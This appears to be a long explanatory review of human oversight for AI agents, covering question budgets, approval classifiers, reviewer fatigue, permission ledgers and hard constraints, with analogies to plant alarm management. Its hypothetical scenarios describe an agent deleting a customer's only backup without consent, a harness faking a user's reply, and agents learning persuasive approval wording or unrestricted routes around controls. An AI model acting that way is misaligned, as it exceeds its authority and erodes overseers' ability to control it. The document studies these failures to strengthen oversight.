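| Budget | Task reward (out of 100) | Share of unlimited reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept | Attention cost saved |
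|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 35.4 | 72% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 question | 42.3 | 86% | 49% | 73% |
| 2 questions | 45.4 | 92% | 71% | 52% |
| 3 questions | 46.6 | 94% | 80% | 36% |
| Unlimited | 49.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Limiting an agent's questions saved 36–73% of attention and kept 86–94% of the reward, but an agent that asks nothing already earns 72% of the reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, measured against that baseline, a one-question limit loses half of the gain from asking. The loss depends on the task. In the online shop, where a customer can list several requirements in one reply, a single question kept 93% of the gain, compared with 20–35% for the retailer, airline and telecoms company.

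The models that ask best can lose the most from a tight limit on questions. In the telecoms sessions with no limit, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.6 questions and scored 31.9 points higher. Raising Astra's limit from one question to two added 12.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models which ask well should be allowed more questions.

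A budget limits how many questions an agent asks but not which ones, so Zhang and colleagues added what they call memory-guided review. Before the agent asks a discretionary question, a second call to the same model checks it against a memory of the session, which stores the user's replies word for word, separately from facts the agent found with its tools. The reviewer approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. Under the same budget, this reduced attention cost by another 13% and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the memory, review removed good and bad questions at similar rates.

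In the online shop, though, the reviewer often blocked the wrong questions. It treated options on a product page as preferences the shopper had expressed, although a list of waist sizes doesn't show which one she wears. Of 3,499 questions it blocked there, 95% were about requirements the shopper had held back.

The value scores couldn't show this failure because the judge scored only questions that agents asked. Zhang and colleagues found it by measuring how many of the shopper's hidden requirements the agents uncovered. Even agents allowed unlimited questions uncovered only 31%. Logs of approval prompts also omit the questions an agent never asked, and unlike the shopping benchmark, they have no list of hidden requirements to check against.

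### The exemption for required confirmations

Zhang and colleagues exempt from the budget every exchange that the company's written policy requires, such as checking a customer's identity or getting her explicit consent before cancelling a booking. Under the agent's instructions, these steps don't count towards the budget and "must still be done."

On average, the exemption seems to work. Agents made 3.4 exempt requests per session without a budget and 3.7 with a one-question budget, so the budget didn't reduce them. But an average can't show whether an agent skipped the confirmation before a particular action.

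With a one-question budget, discretionary and exempt requests together fall from about 6.3 per session to 4.5, and roughly four-fifths of those 4.5 are exempt. If each exempt request takes one unit of attention, the saving in attention shrinks from 73% to 38%. A product team that still wants fewer interruptions will have little left to cut except the requirements behind the exempt requests.

A language model decides which requests are exempt from the budget. Zhang and colleagues compared its labels with those of two people on 100 cases and found 91% agreement on average, while the two people agreed with each other 90% of the time. That is good enough for comparing how much attention different agents use, but less reassuring for protecting safety-critical approvals, because every disagreement affected whether a request counted towards the budget. If the model mistakes a mandatory confirmation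 for an optional question, the harness can refuse it once the budget is used up. The 91% figure doesn't show how many disagreements were of this kind. The remaining 9% also isn't an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately mixed different kinds of request in the sample, which included only four cases from the online shop.

Combined requests create another weakness, because the classifier treats a whole message as discretionary if any part of it is optional. If an airline's agent has used up its budget and asks, "Shall I cancel your booking, and would you like to hear about hotel offers?", the harness withholds the whole message, including the confirmation that the policy requires. The agent can then send the confirmation separately, but it has to work out that it should. With a one-question budget, 64% of discretionary messages combined two or more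 questions.

### When no rule lists the danger

The exemption covers only requests that a written policy requires. The classifier is instructed not to count a request as required just because it is useful. The online shop has no written policy, so "Shall I buy this?" normally counts as a discretionary question. An agent that has used up its questions on size and colour can't ask before it spends the customer's money. Nobody loses money in the simulation, but a developer who copied the design into a real shop would have removed the customer's chance to refuse a purchase.

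Suppose a software company limits its coding agent to two questions. Company policy requires confirmation before a production deployment but doesn't mention backups. The agent uses its questions to ask about a naming convention and which test library to use. An hour later the disk is full, and the agent finds an old snapshot that might be the only backup of a customer database. It drafts a third question to the user.

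The classifier finds no rule about snapshots and labels the question discretionary. Because the budget is used up, the harness withholds the question and tells the agent to continue with the information it has, the policy's defaults and its own judgement. If the agent keeps asking, Zhang and colleagues' system inserts a ready-made reply in the user's voice, "Please proceed with the information I've already given you." The user never wrote that reply and never saw the question. The agent may still leave the snapshot alone, and if it still keeps asking, the system eventually replaces the request with a statement that it can't make further progress. But the agent has been told to carry on, and if it deletes the snapshot, the missed-request rate goes up even though the agent recognised the danger and tried to ask.

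The ready-made reply could do further damage if an automated reviewer later treated it as a real message. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, one such reviewer, already tends to infer consent that users haven't given. No one has observed this failure, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test their budget alongside such a reviewer, so it is a risk for developers to check.

A cap also lets through the earliest questions, which is bad for safety because agents usually clarify a task at the start and reach the irreversible step later. Without a budget, 76% of optional requests were clarifications, 19% were suggestions and 5% were confirmations. With a one-question budget, 94% were clarifications, and Zhang and colleagues note that the cap mainly removed later requests. Given the number of requests per session, these shares imply that optional confirmations fell from about 0.14 per session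 to at most 0.05. Many of these confirmations were probably pointless, but an agent's last check before an unlisted danger would also be an optional confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues don't reply to this objection. They discuss simulated users, the small number of annotators and budgets that don't adapt to the task in their limitations section, and annotators' pay and the use of data in their ethics statement, but in neither do they discuss dangerous actions that no policy lists. They could reply that they set out to measure attention, and that whoever writes the policy should decide which actions need confirmation. That is a fair defence of the experiment but a weaker defence of using the budget in a product, because the design relies on a complete list yet has the agent continue when the list turns out to be incomplete.

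The simplest repair is for the harness to block a hard-to-undo action whenever it withholds the agent's request for permission. The agent would leave the snapshot where it is and mention it in its final report. This keeps the cap but leaves some work unfinished. A developer could also reserve one question for irreversible actions, although the agent could not then ask about a second such action. People who regard authorisation as a hard constraint would let these requests through regardless of the cap. Any of these changes would still require the harness to recognise that deleting the snapshot is dangerous without a rule that names it.

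## The case for redesigning the work of the human reviewer

Classifiers and question budgets reduce the number of requests that reach a person, but they do not improve her judgement of the rest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should focus on improving that judgement. In their view, people are failing at a job that nobody designed for them. The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal, judge each proposed action as an expert would, remember what the agent did an hour ago and foresee what could go wrong.

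Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the job gets harder the longer someone does it. A developer who delegates her coding gets less practice at it, so she may slowly become worse at spotting a bad proposal. They want developers and employers to redesign the reviewer's work before giving up on human review.

### A problem from the control room

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a similar problem in process plants and aircraft. Engineers automate what they can because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that same operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

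Bainbridge thought this would go badly for several reasons. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few small adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have only a novice's skill when something goes wrong and they have to take over. They also lack context. In manually run plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that.

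Bainbridge also wrote, citing earlier experiments, that even a highly motivated person can watch a display attentively for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy out readings without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, Bainbridge called checking its decisions "an impossible task", because the operator has no obvious basis for judging them.

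Her argument applies only partly to agents. The half-hour limit concerns watching for rare events, so it applies more to someone following an agent's work on a screen than to someone answering a prompt. Her point about lack of context applies more directly. An engineer who has been in meetings while an agent worked for three hours must decide whether to let it delete a database snapshot, with little idea of the steps that led to the request.

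Bainbridge also gives some support to automated review, since she thought an automatic alarm had to monitor for rare faults. But someone must still notice when the alarm fails. She therefore suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for the same reason, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

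There is less evidence that agents cause a similar loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and on research into other uses of AI and automation, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from reviewing an agent. Nicolas Spatola's research is more relevant. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he reports that people who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors, though he gives no figures.

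Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This is their reply to the objection a sceptic might raise, that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines.

### Five changes to the job

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures, some for agent developers and others for organisations that use agents. The table shows how five of the main measures apply to the engineer and the snapshot.

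| Change | What happens in this case | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record one's own judgement first | She notes which backups must stay before she sees the agent's proposal | Anchoring, the tendency to agree with a recommendation seen before forming a view | Tested with a simulated adviser, not an acting agent |
| Answer a question about what the approval rests on | She names the assumption that another backup exists | Accepting a plausible proposal without examining it | Tested on AI-written plans for writing tasks |
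| Review a whole unit of work | She sees the entire clean-up as one set of changes | Fatigue from small prompts, and losing sight of how actions fit together | Studied with a coding agent, but not against step-by-step approval |
| Take breaks and rotate | A colleague takes over after a fixed period | Fading attention | A proposal for agents, drawing on older research on automation |
| Separate the reviewer from whoever gains | Someone who doesn't need the disk space decides | A motive to approve | A proposal for agents |

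The question about assumptions is useful because it points the engineer to a fact she can check. Reviewing a whole unit of work is riskier here, because it protects the snapshot only if the software holds back the deletion until she has reviewed the work.

Separating the person who approves an agent's action from the person who wants the task finished would change current practice the most, since they are usually the same person. The Straits Times reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, which goes some way towards this separation. But a senior engineer with the same deadline may still want to approve the change, which is one reason Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

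They propose that employers watch for signs that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. She might review requests faster while approving the same share of them, or miss an error planted to test her. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge her performance. Reviewers might also learn to appear attentive, for instance by leaving a prompt open for a minute before approving it.

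Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't run trials of these measures. They label two of the measures as new. One would track whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise, and the other would track whether an agent's style changes as the reviewer tires. The rest come from earlier work, much of it about AI that gives advice but doesn't act.

### Making people think before they accept advice

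Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. One proposed remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or accept advice. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with its confidence level. Those in the cognitive forcing group either made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it or had to click to see it.

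The results below are for the questions on which the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both the removal and the replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI gave bad advice about which ingredient to remove, cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing it. People in the forcing group still did much worse than people who had no AI. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, they followed the AI's wrong answer 26% of the time, compared with 30% for people who saw it immediately, a difference that was not statistically significant. The three kinds of forcing also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that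 recording a judgement first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

The evidence that users disliked the designs that helped them is mixed, though reports of this experiment often mention it. Participants rated cognitive forcing as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They were only slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), and that difference could be due to chance. But people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A vendor that chose between designs by user satisfaction could therefore choose the less safe one.

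It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to approving an agent's actions. The session took about 15 minutes, and the AI was wrong often enough to give participants good reason to doubt it. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, cognitive forcing made no difference to accuracy. An engineer might approve hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one, and by then she may be typing her reasons without thinking, as Bainbridge's operators did when they filled in their logs.

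### Questions about an AI's plan

A more recent experiment applied cognitive forcing to plans, which agents often show users before starting work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ahana Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a step. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

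Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered them accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who answered the what-if questions. But their rate didn't differ significantly from the control group's, so we can't tell from the experiment whether asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work accurately, although its unadjusted accuracy was the highest of the four groups. The order of the other groups was also reversed, and people were more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted result. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, which would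 mean that the questions about assumptions helped rather than harmed accuracy.

Even a clear benefit would need to be tested further on agents that take actions, because a faulty essay plan leaves time to correct it. The participants also had no work deadline or production system to worry about.

### Reviewing an agent's finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Before handing the work over, participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

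Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they left in, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor safeguard. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, which supports choosing reviewers for their expertise, though each of those groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is weak evidence against the hope that people will simply adapt.

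The study is also relevant to reviewing a whole unit of work. The participants reviewed a complete function, with no stream of prompts to wear them down, and still missed most of the defects. They might have done worse approving the code line by line, but Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test that.

People seemed to look harder just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and hidden defects that came at any distance after a visible failure were no more likely to be fixed than those that came before one. If the effect is real, a visible failure makes reviewers more careful for only a few minutes.

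Feedback may help more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the rise, because every participant received the feedback.

Review times and keystrokes could also mislead employers who want to monitor attention. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so a short review is not clear evidence of carelessness. Successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, and software that treated keystrokes as a sign of engagement would have rated them lower for it.

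### Deciding in advance what needs approval

Reviewers would find extra questions and pauses unbearable on every command. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore specify in advance what an agent may do alone, and save the reviewer's attention for everything else. Developers already do some of this. Dhanorkar and Passi (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls beforehand, planned work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Passi is also one of Mitchell's co-authors, so the study isn't independent support for the proposal.

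People can write an agent's limits badly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote a policy in advance and others relied on human approval as the agent worked. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done) than human approval. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. Still, the result suggests that asking users to write the limits themselves can let more overreach through.

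Human approval was hardly secure either, since people approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw. They caught about 60%, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't show which design is better, but it makes it hard to treat either figure as a fixed limit on what human reviewers can do.

### What Article 14 requires

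The EU AI Act already makes the reviewer's abilities partly the developer's responsibility. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
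- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants at the start that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, and most of the hidden defects still got through. A similar warning above every approval button might change very little. Mitchell and colleagues complain that oversight rules of this kind set out what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

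These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside both groups, so Article 14 would not govern most of the approval prompts that developers see.

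### Whether people can do the job at all

Ben Green doubted that better rules would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight those policies assign to them. He thought such policies could also make matters worse, because having a human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts responsibility away from the officials and companies that chose it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the reviewer takes the blame for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

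Mitchell and colleagues cite Green to support their own argument. They accept that reviewers often fail but blame the conditions of the work, which developers and employers can change. Buçinca's experiment partly supports this, because people caught more of the same AI's mistakes when the interface made them think first. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that breaks, rotation, separate reviewers and later audits don't depend on tired reviewers noticing that they are tired.

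This reply only partly answers Green's objection. A redesigned job can be better than the old one and still not be good enough. The people in Buçinca's forcing group did better than those with the ordinary design, but they still caught far fewer errors than people with no AI. If a reviewer's catch rate rises from 10% to 30%, she still approves 70% of the dangerous actions put to her. Her review may be worthwhile as one protection among several, but it would be reckless to rely on it alone to protect the only backup of a customer database.

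Green proposed that a government agency should have to present evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before adopting an algorithm. An employer could apply the evidence requirement to AI agents by testing its reviewers on realistic dangerous requests, at their normal workload and late in a shift, before relying on their approval for protection.

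## The case for keeping critical approvals outside the trade-off

Even a rested and well-trained reviewer can't refuse a request that never reaches her. Supporters of a fourth view therefore want companies to decide in advance which actions need a person's consent, and to let developers reduce interruptions only among actions that people have already authorised. An agent could skip a question about naming conventions because the answer isn't worth the user's time, but it would have to ask before deleting a company's only backup, however much time it could save by not asking.

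This view is compatible with much of the other three. A classifier may still review routine commands, and a budget may still limit optional questions. Supporters of this view object only to a single score that treats a missing approval as one penalty among several.

### A price and a prohibition

In reinforcement learning, developers often discourage bad behaviour by subtracting points for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of an agent that loses 100 points for a collision. The agent may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more than 100 points in other rewards by doing so, or if its estimates of future reward are wrong.

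*SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses once between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the safe action earns 1 point, while the risky one earns 2 but breaks a rule once in 10,000 tries. A penalty of 1,000 points for breaking the rule lowers the risky action's expected reward by only 0.1, so the agent still takes the risk. The penalty would have to exceed 10,000 points to make the agent choose the safe action. If the violation were a hundred times rarer, the penalty would have to exceed a million points, and penalties that large make the reward hard to learn from.

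Penalties are a reasonable way to handle risk when the developer can estimate the size of the harm and the agent can estimate its probability. If the penalty matches the real harm and the chance of harm is tiny, taking the risk may be the better decision. With an unfamiliar database snapshot, however, neither estimate may be possible. Requiring consent also leaves the decision with the person entitled to make it. The owner of a database may refuse for reasons the agent doesn't know, and estimating the risk well doesn't give the agent the owner's authority to decide.

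A constraint separates the rule from the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, the standard model for this, the developer looks for the policy π (the agent's way of choosing actions) that solves

maximise *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*꜀(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward, *J*꜀ is the expected total safety cost and *d* is the limit on that cost. No amount of reward makes up for exceeding the limit.

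This version is still too weak for approvals because the limit applies to an average. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy such a limit while individual runs break the rule. An agent allowed, on average, one unauthorised deletion per thousand sessions could destroy a customer's only backup and remain within the limit.

Training also tends to turn the constraint back into a trade-off. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers typically solve the problem by subtracting λ(*J*꜀ − *d*) from the reward, where λ is a weight they adjust during training. The agent therefore still learns from a weighted sum. A safety-critical approval needs a rule that holds for every action, and the most dependable way to enforce it is to have the harness block the action unless a human consents. *SARC* takes a similar approach,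 placing hard constraints in the system's architecture.

### Permission as a record

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule of this kind with ordinary trade-offs. The paper surveys agents that offer help nobody explicitly requested. At each step, such an agent can stay silent, ask, assist with a suggestion that the user may reject, or act. Before it compares the value of these options, it discards any that lack permission or carry too much risk, leaving what the paper calls the admissible set.

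An action has permission only if a ledger of the user's authorisations covers it. The risk is acceptable only if

P(*L* > *H*) ≤ ε,

where *L* is the loss the action might cause, *H* is the threshold beyond which a loss is unacceptable, and ε is the highest chance of such a loss that the organisation will tolerate. The agent then picks the most valuable admissible option, and at this stage the cost of interrupting the user counts as usual.

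Suppose the owner has approved the deletion of an old snapshot, but the agent estimates a 3% chance that it is the only backup. If the company tolerates at most a 0.1% chance of permanent data loss, the agent still can't delete the snapshot until it finds another copy. And even an agent that has confirmed another copy exists needs permission to delete the snapshot.

The risk bound is the weaker of these protections. Unlike the permission requirement, it depends on the agent's own estimate, so an action can pass because the agent confidently underestimates its risk. It also applies to each action separately, and a thousand actions that each carry a 0.1% risk of severe loss would cause one such loss on average.

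Each entry in the ledger records the authorised object, purpose and action, and when the permission expires. The ledger changes only when the system verifies that someone has given consent, changed its scope or withdrawn it. When the user accepts a suggestion, ignores a message or undoes a change, the agent updates its estimate of what the user wants, but not the ledger. An engineer who has approved forty snapshot deletions one at a time will probably approve the forty-first. The agent can predict this, but it still has to ask because the ledger contains no permission to delete that snapshot.

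A strict ledger would address the typical mistake of Claude Code's classifier, which is to treat a user's request as consent to something she never mentioned. But Tang and colleagues don't specify how the system should verify consent. If another language model verified it by reading the conversation, that model could make the same mistake and record it in the ledger.

A user can also give real consent that is far too broad. An "always allow" click is deliberate, but a badly designed ledger could record it as permission for every later deletion. To limit this, Tang and colleagues would tie each permission to an object, a purpose and a duration. They would also grant permission in tiers, with separate consent for reading, drafting, reversible changes, outside communication and irreversible commitments.

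An agent without permission to act may still ask for it, which matters most when the agent is discouraged from asking. Under an interruption budget, the harness could withhold the question about the snapshot and tell the agent to continue. In Tang and colleagues' model, questions also carry a penalty and may run out, but an agent that doesn't ask must leave the snapshot alone.

Tang and colleagues offer the model as a way to analyse agents, and they haven't built or tested an agent that follows it. The model makes the principle clear but provides no evidence about how well the principle works in practice.

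### What a request costs the agent

The formula that Zhang and colleagues use to compare agents shows how even a small price on attention can discourage approvals:

utility = reward − 0.03 × attention cost.

The reward runs from 0 to 1, and 0.03 is an illustrative value for one unit of the user's attention. A request takes 1 to 3 units, so it lowers utility by 0.03 to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues exempt required confirmations from their main measure and don't train agents on this formula. The example below subtracts this penalty for an approval only to show what would happen without the exemption.

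Suppose an agent needs to free disk space and earns a reward of 1 for finishing, whether or not the snapshot it deletes was the only backup.

| What happens | Utility if the agent can delete without permission | Utility if the harness requires permission |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the snapshot without asking | 1.00 | Not possible |
| The agent asks and the owner approves | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
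| The agent asks, the owner refuses and the job stays unfinished | −0.09 to −0.03 | −0.09 to −0.03 |
| The agent leaves the snapshot and the job stays unfinished | 0 | 0 |

Without the constraint, deleting the snapshot immediately always scores best, because the agent's reward omits the harm that asking for permission is meant to prevent. With the constraint, the agent has the same reward but can finish the job only by asking. If the owner approves nine requests in ten, asking scores 0.81 to 0.87 on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The developer gets this result without assigning a value to the database.

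Including the harm in the reward helps only partly. Suppose that losing the only backup subtracts 10 from the reward, and the owner always refuses the deletion when the snapshot is the only backup. Asking then raises the agent's expected reward only if it puts the chance that the snapshot is the only backup above 0.33% for the request with the smallest penalty, or above 1% for the one with the largest. An agent that estimates the chance at 0.2% still deletes the snapshot without asking.

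An inattentive owner makes this worse. If she catches only 13.6% of dangerous requests, the rate among testers in Anthropic's experiment, the thresholds rise to about 2.5% and 7.4%. The agent therefore has less reason to consult her when she reads less carefully. An optimiser would remove her approval as an efficiency gain, when Mitchell and colleagues would want the employer to give her a break or a replacement.

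The constraint doesn't remove every bad incentive. An agent that needs approval to finish its job may learn to word its requests persuasively. It may also learn to reach the same result through an action that nobody thought to restrict.

### A protected list

A company could apply the principle by writing a short list of protected actions and the terms of consent for each. An entry for backups might look like this.

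| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Protected action | Deleting or overwriting any backup of a customer database |
| Who can consent | The database's owner, who must be someone other than the person running the agent |
| What the consent covers | One named snapshot, for one stated purpose, for one hour |
| If nobody answers | The snapshot stays, and the agent continues with other work and reports the open request |
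| Who can change the entry | The head of infrastructure, through a separate request outside the agent's session |

Software outside the model has to enforce the list. The harness can do this, but the database service is a better place for it. The company can give the agent a login that can't delete backups, and have a separate service delete them once the owner consents. The restricted login also stops a deletion hidden inside a script. A protected action can still go ahead with the right person's consent, unlike an action under a hard deny, which a user's request can't unlock.

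An unanswered request should never count as permission, though permission already given can expire. Teams that run agents overnight will dislike this rule, but they can lose less time by letting the agent do other work while it waits, or by asking for consent before the run starts. Approving the request automatically after an hour would keep the work moving, but it would treat the owner's absence as agreement.

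Developers should also leave protected requests out of the agent's reward and any target for reducing interruptions. A penalty would discourage the agent from making them. A bonus for each request would encourage needless ones, which would tire the owner, and a bonus for each approval would favour persuasive wording. Developers should still count these requests separately, since a sudden drop might mean the agent has found a way around the list.

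Changes to the list need separate consent because people make poor decisions about it while waiting for a job to finish. An engineer in that position is likely to click any button that stops the prompt from coming back. The prompt should therefore let her approve or refuse only the action in front of her, and the agent should have no access to the list.

When enforcement works, the missed-request rate for actions on the list is zero. The catch rate still depends on the owner, and the list can protect only actions that the people writing it recognise as dangerous.

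### How plants manage critical alarms

Refineries and chemical plants faced a similar problem with alarms. Operators at Esso's plant in Longford, Australia, dealt with 300 to 400 alarms a day, and with 8,500 in a 12-hour shift during one incident, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, operators faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, reports that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective.

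Engineers responded partly by reducing the total number of alarms. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. These targets are hard to meet. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity. One of them went off 921 times in a week, about once every 11 minutes, which alone nearly reached the recommended maximum. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The average rate fell by 26%, from ten alarms every ten minutes to about seven, which was still far above the target.

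Critical alarms also received separate treatment. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, groups alarms into classes that share requirements for testing, training and audit. Fitzpatrick explains in *Alarm management life cycle* that "highly managed" classes need more documentation, and that changes to safety alarms may need a different level of approval. Recording an alarm's class in the management software also helps prevent people from accidentally deleting important alarms.

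Fitzpatrick, who heads the standard's committee, gives the example of a detector for hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas. If the detector keeps going off, staff may raise its threshold to stop what look like nuisance alarms. But the alarms may come from a sampling procedure that releases gas every time workers use it. An audit of the whole class can reveal both the changed threshold and the unsafe procedure. A team that removes an annoying approval prompt could make the same mistake, because a recurring prompt may mean that the agent keeps trying something dangerous.

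British guidance draws a similar line. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* gives examples in which alarms about equipment reliability are general, while alarms that reduce the risk of a major accident are highly managed. Under EEMUA 191, as HSE's *Control systems* summarises it, a safety-related alarm should:

- work independently of the process control system and of ordinary alarms;
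- have a simple written response in which the operator has trained;
- look different from other alarms and have the highest priority;
- stay on view for as long as it is active.

The same guidance advises plants not to raise alarms for matters that don't deserve an operator's attention. SINTEF's *Principles for alarm systems design* adds that important safety alarms must remain usable even when the operator is overloaded. For agents, this suggests a separate channel for protected requests, so that a request to delete a backup never appears between two requests to run a test.

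If an operator ignores an alarm, the dangerous process continues unless an automatic system stops it, but an action that needs approval doesn't happen if the owner ignores the request. A protected approval is therefore more like an interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous control action, except that a person can release it.

Plant engineers also expect less of human operators. HSE's guidance on control systems assumes that even in a well-designed system, an operator fails to act correctly about one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. A plant that claims an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold has to treat the alarm system, including the operator, as a safety system with its own reliability requirements. In the experiments described earlier, people who reviewed agents' actions failed far more often than one time in ten.

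### The cost of a stop that doctors couldn't click past

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. This is close to an approval gate on a protected action. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop, which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had published in 2010.

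The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomised 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals into groups of 985 and 986. (The total also appears in print as 1,981, which doesn't match the group sizes.) In one group, a pop-up blocked any order that would combine the drugs. Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that they needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, a reason they gave for only seven alerts. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned to warn the clinicians, as was usual practice.

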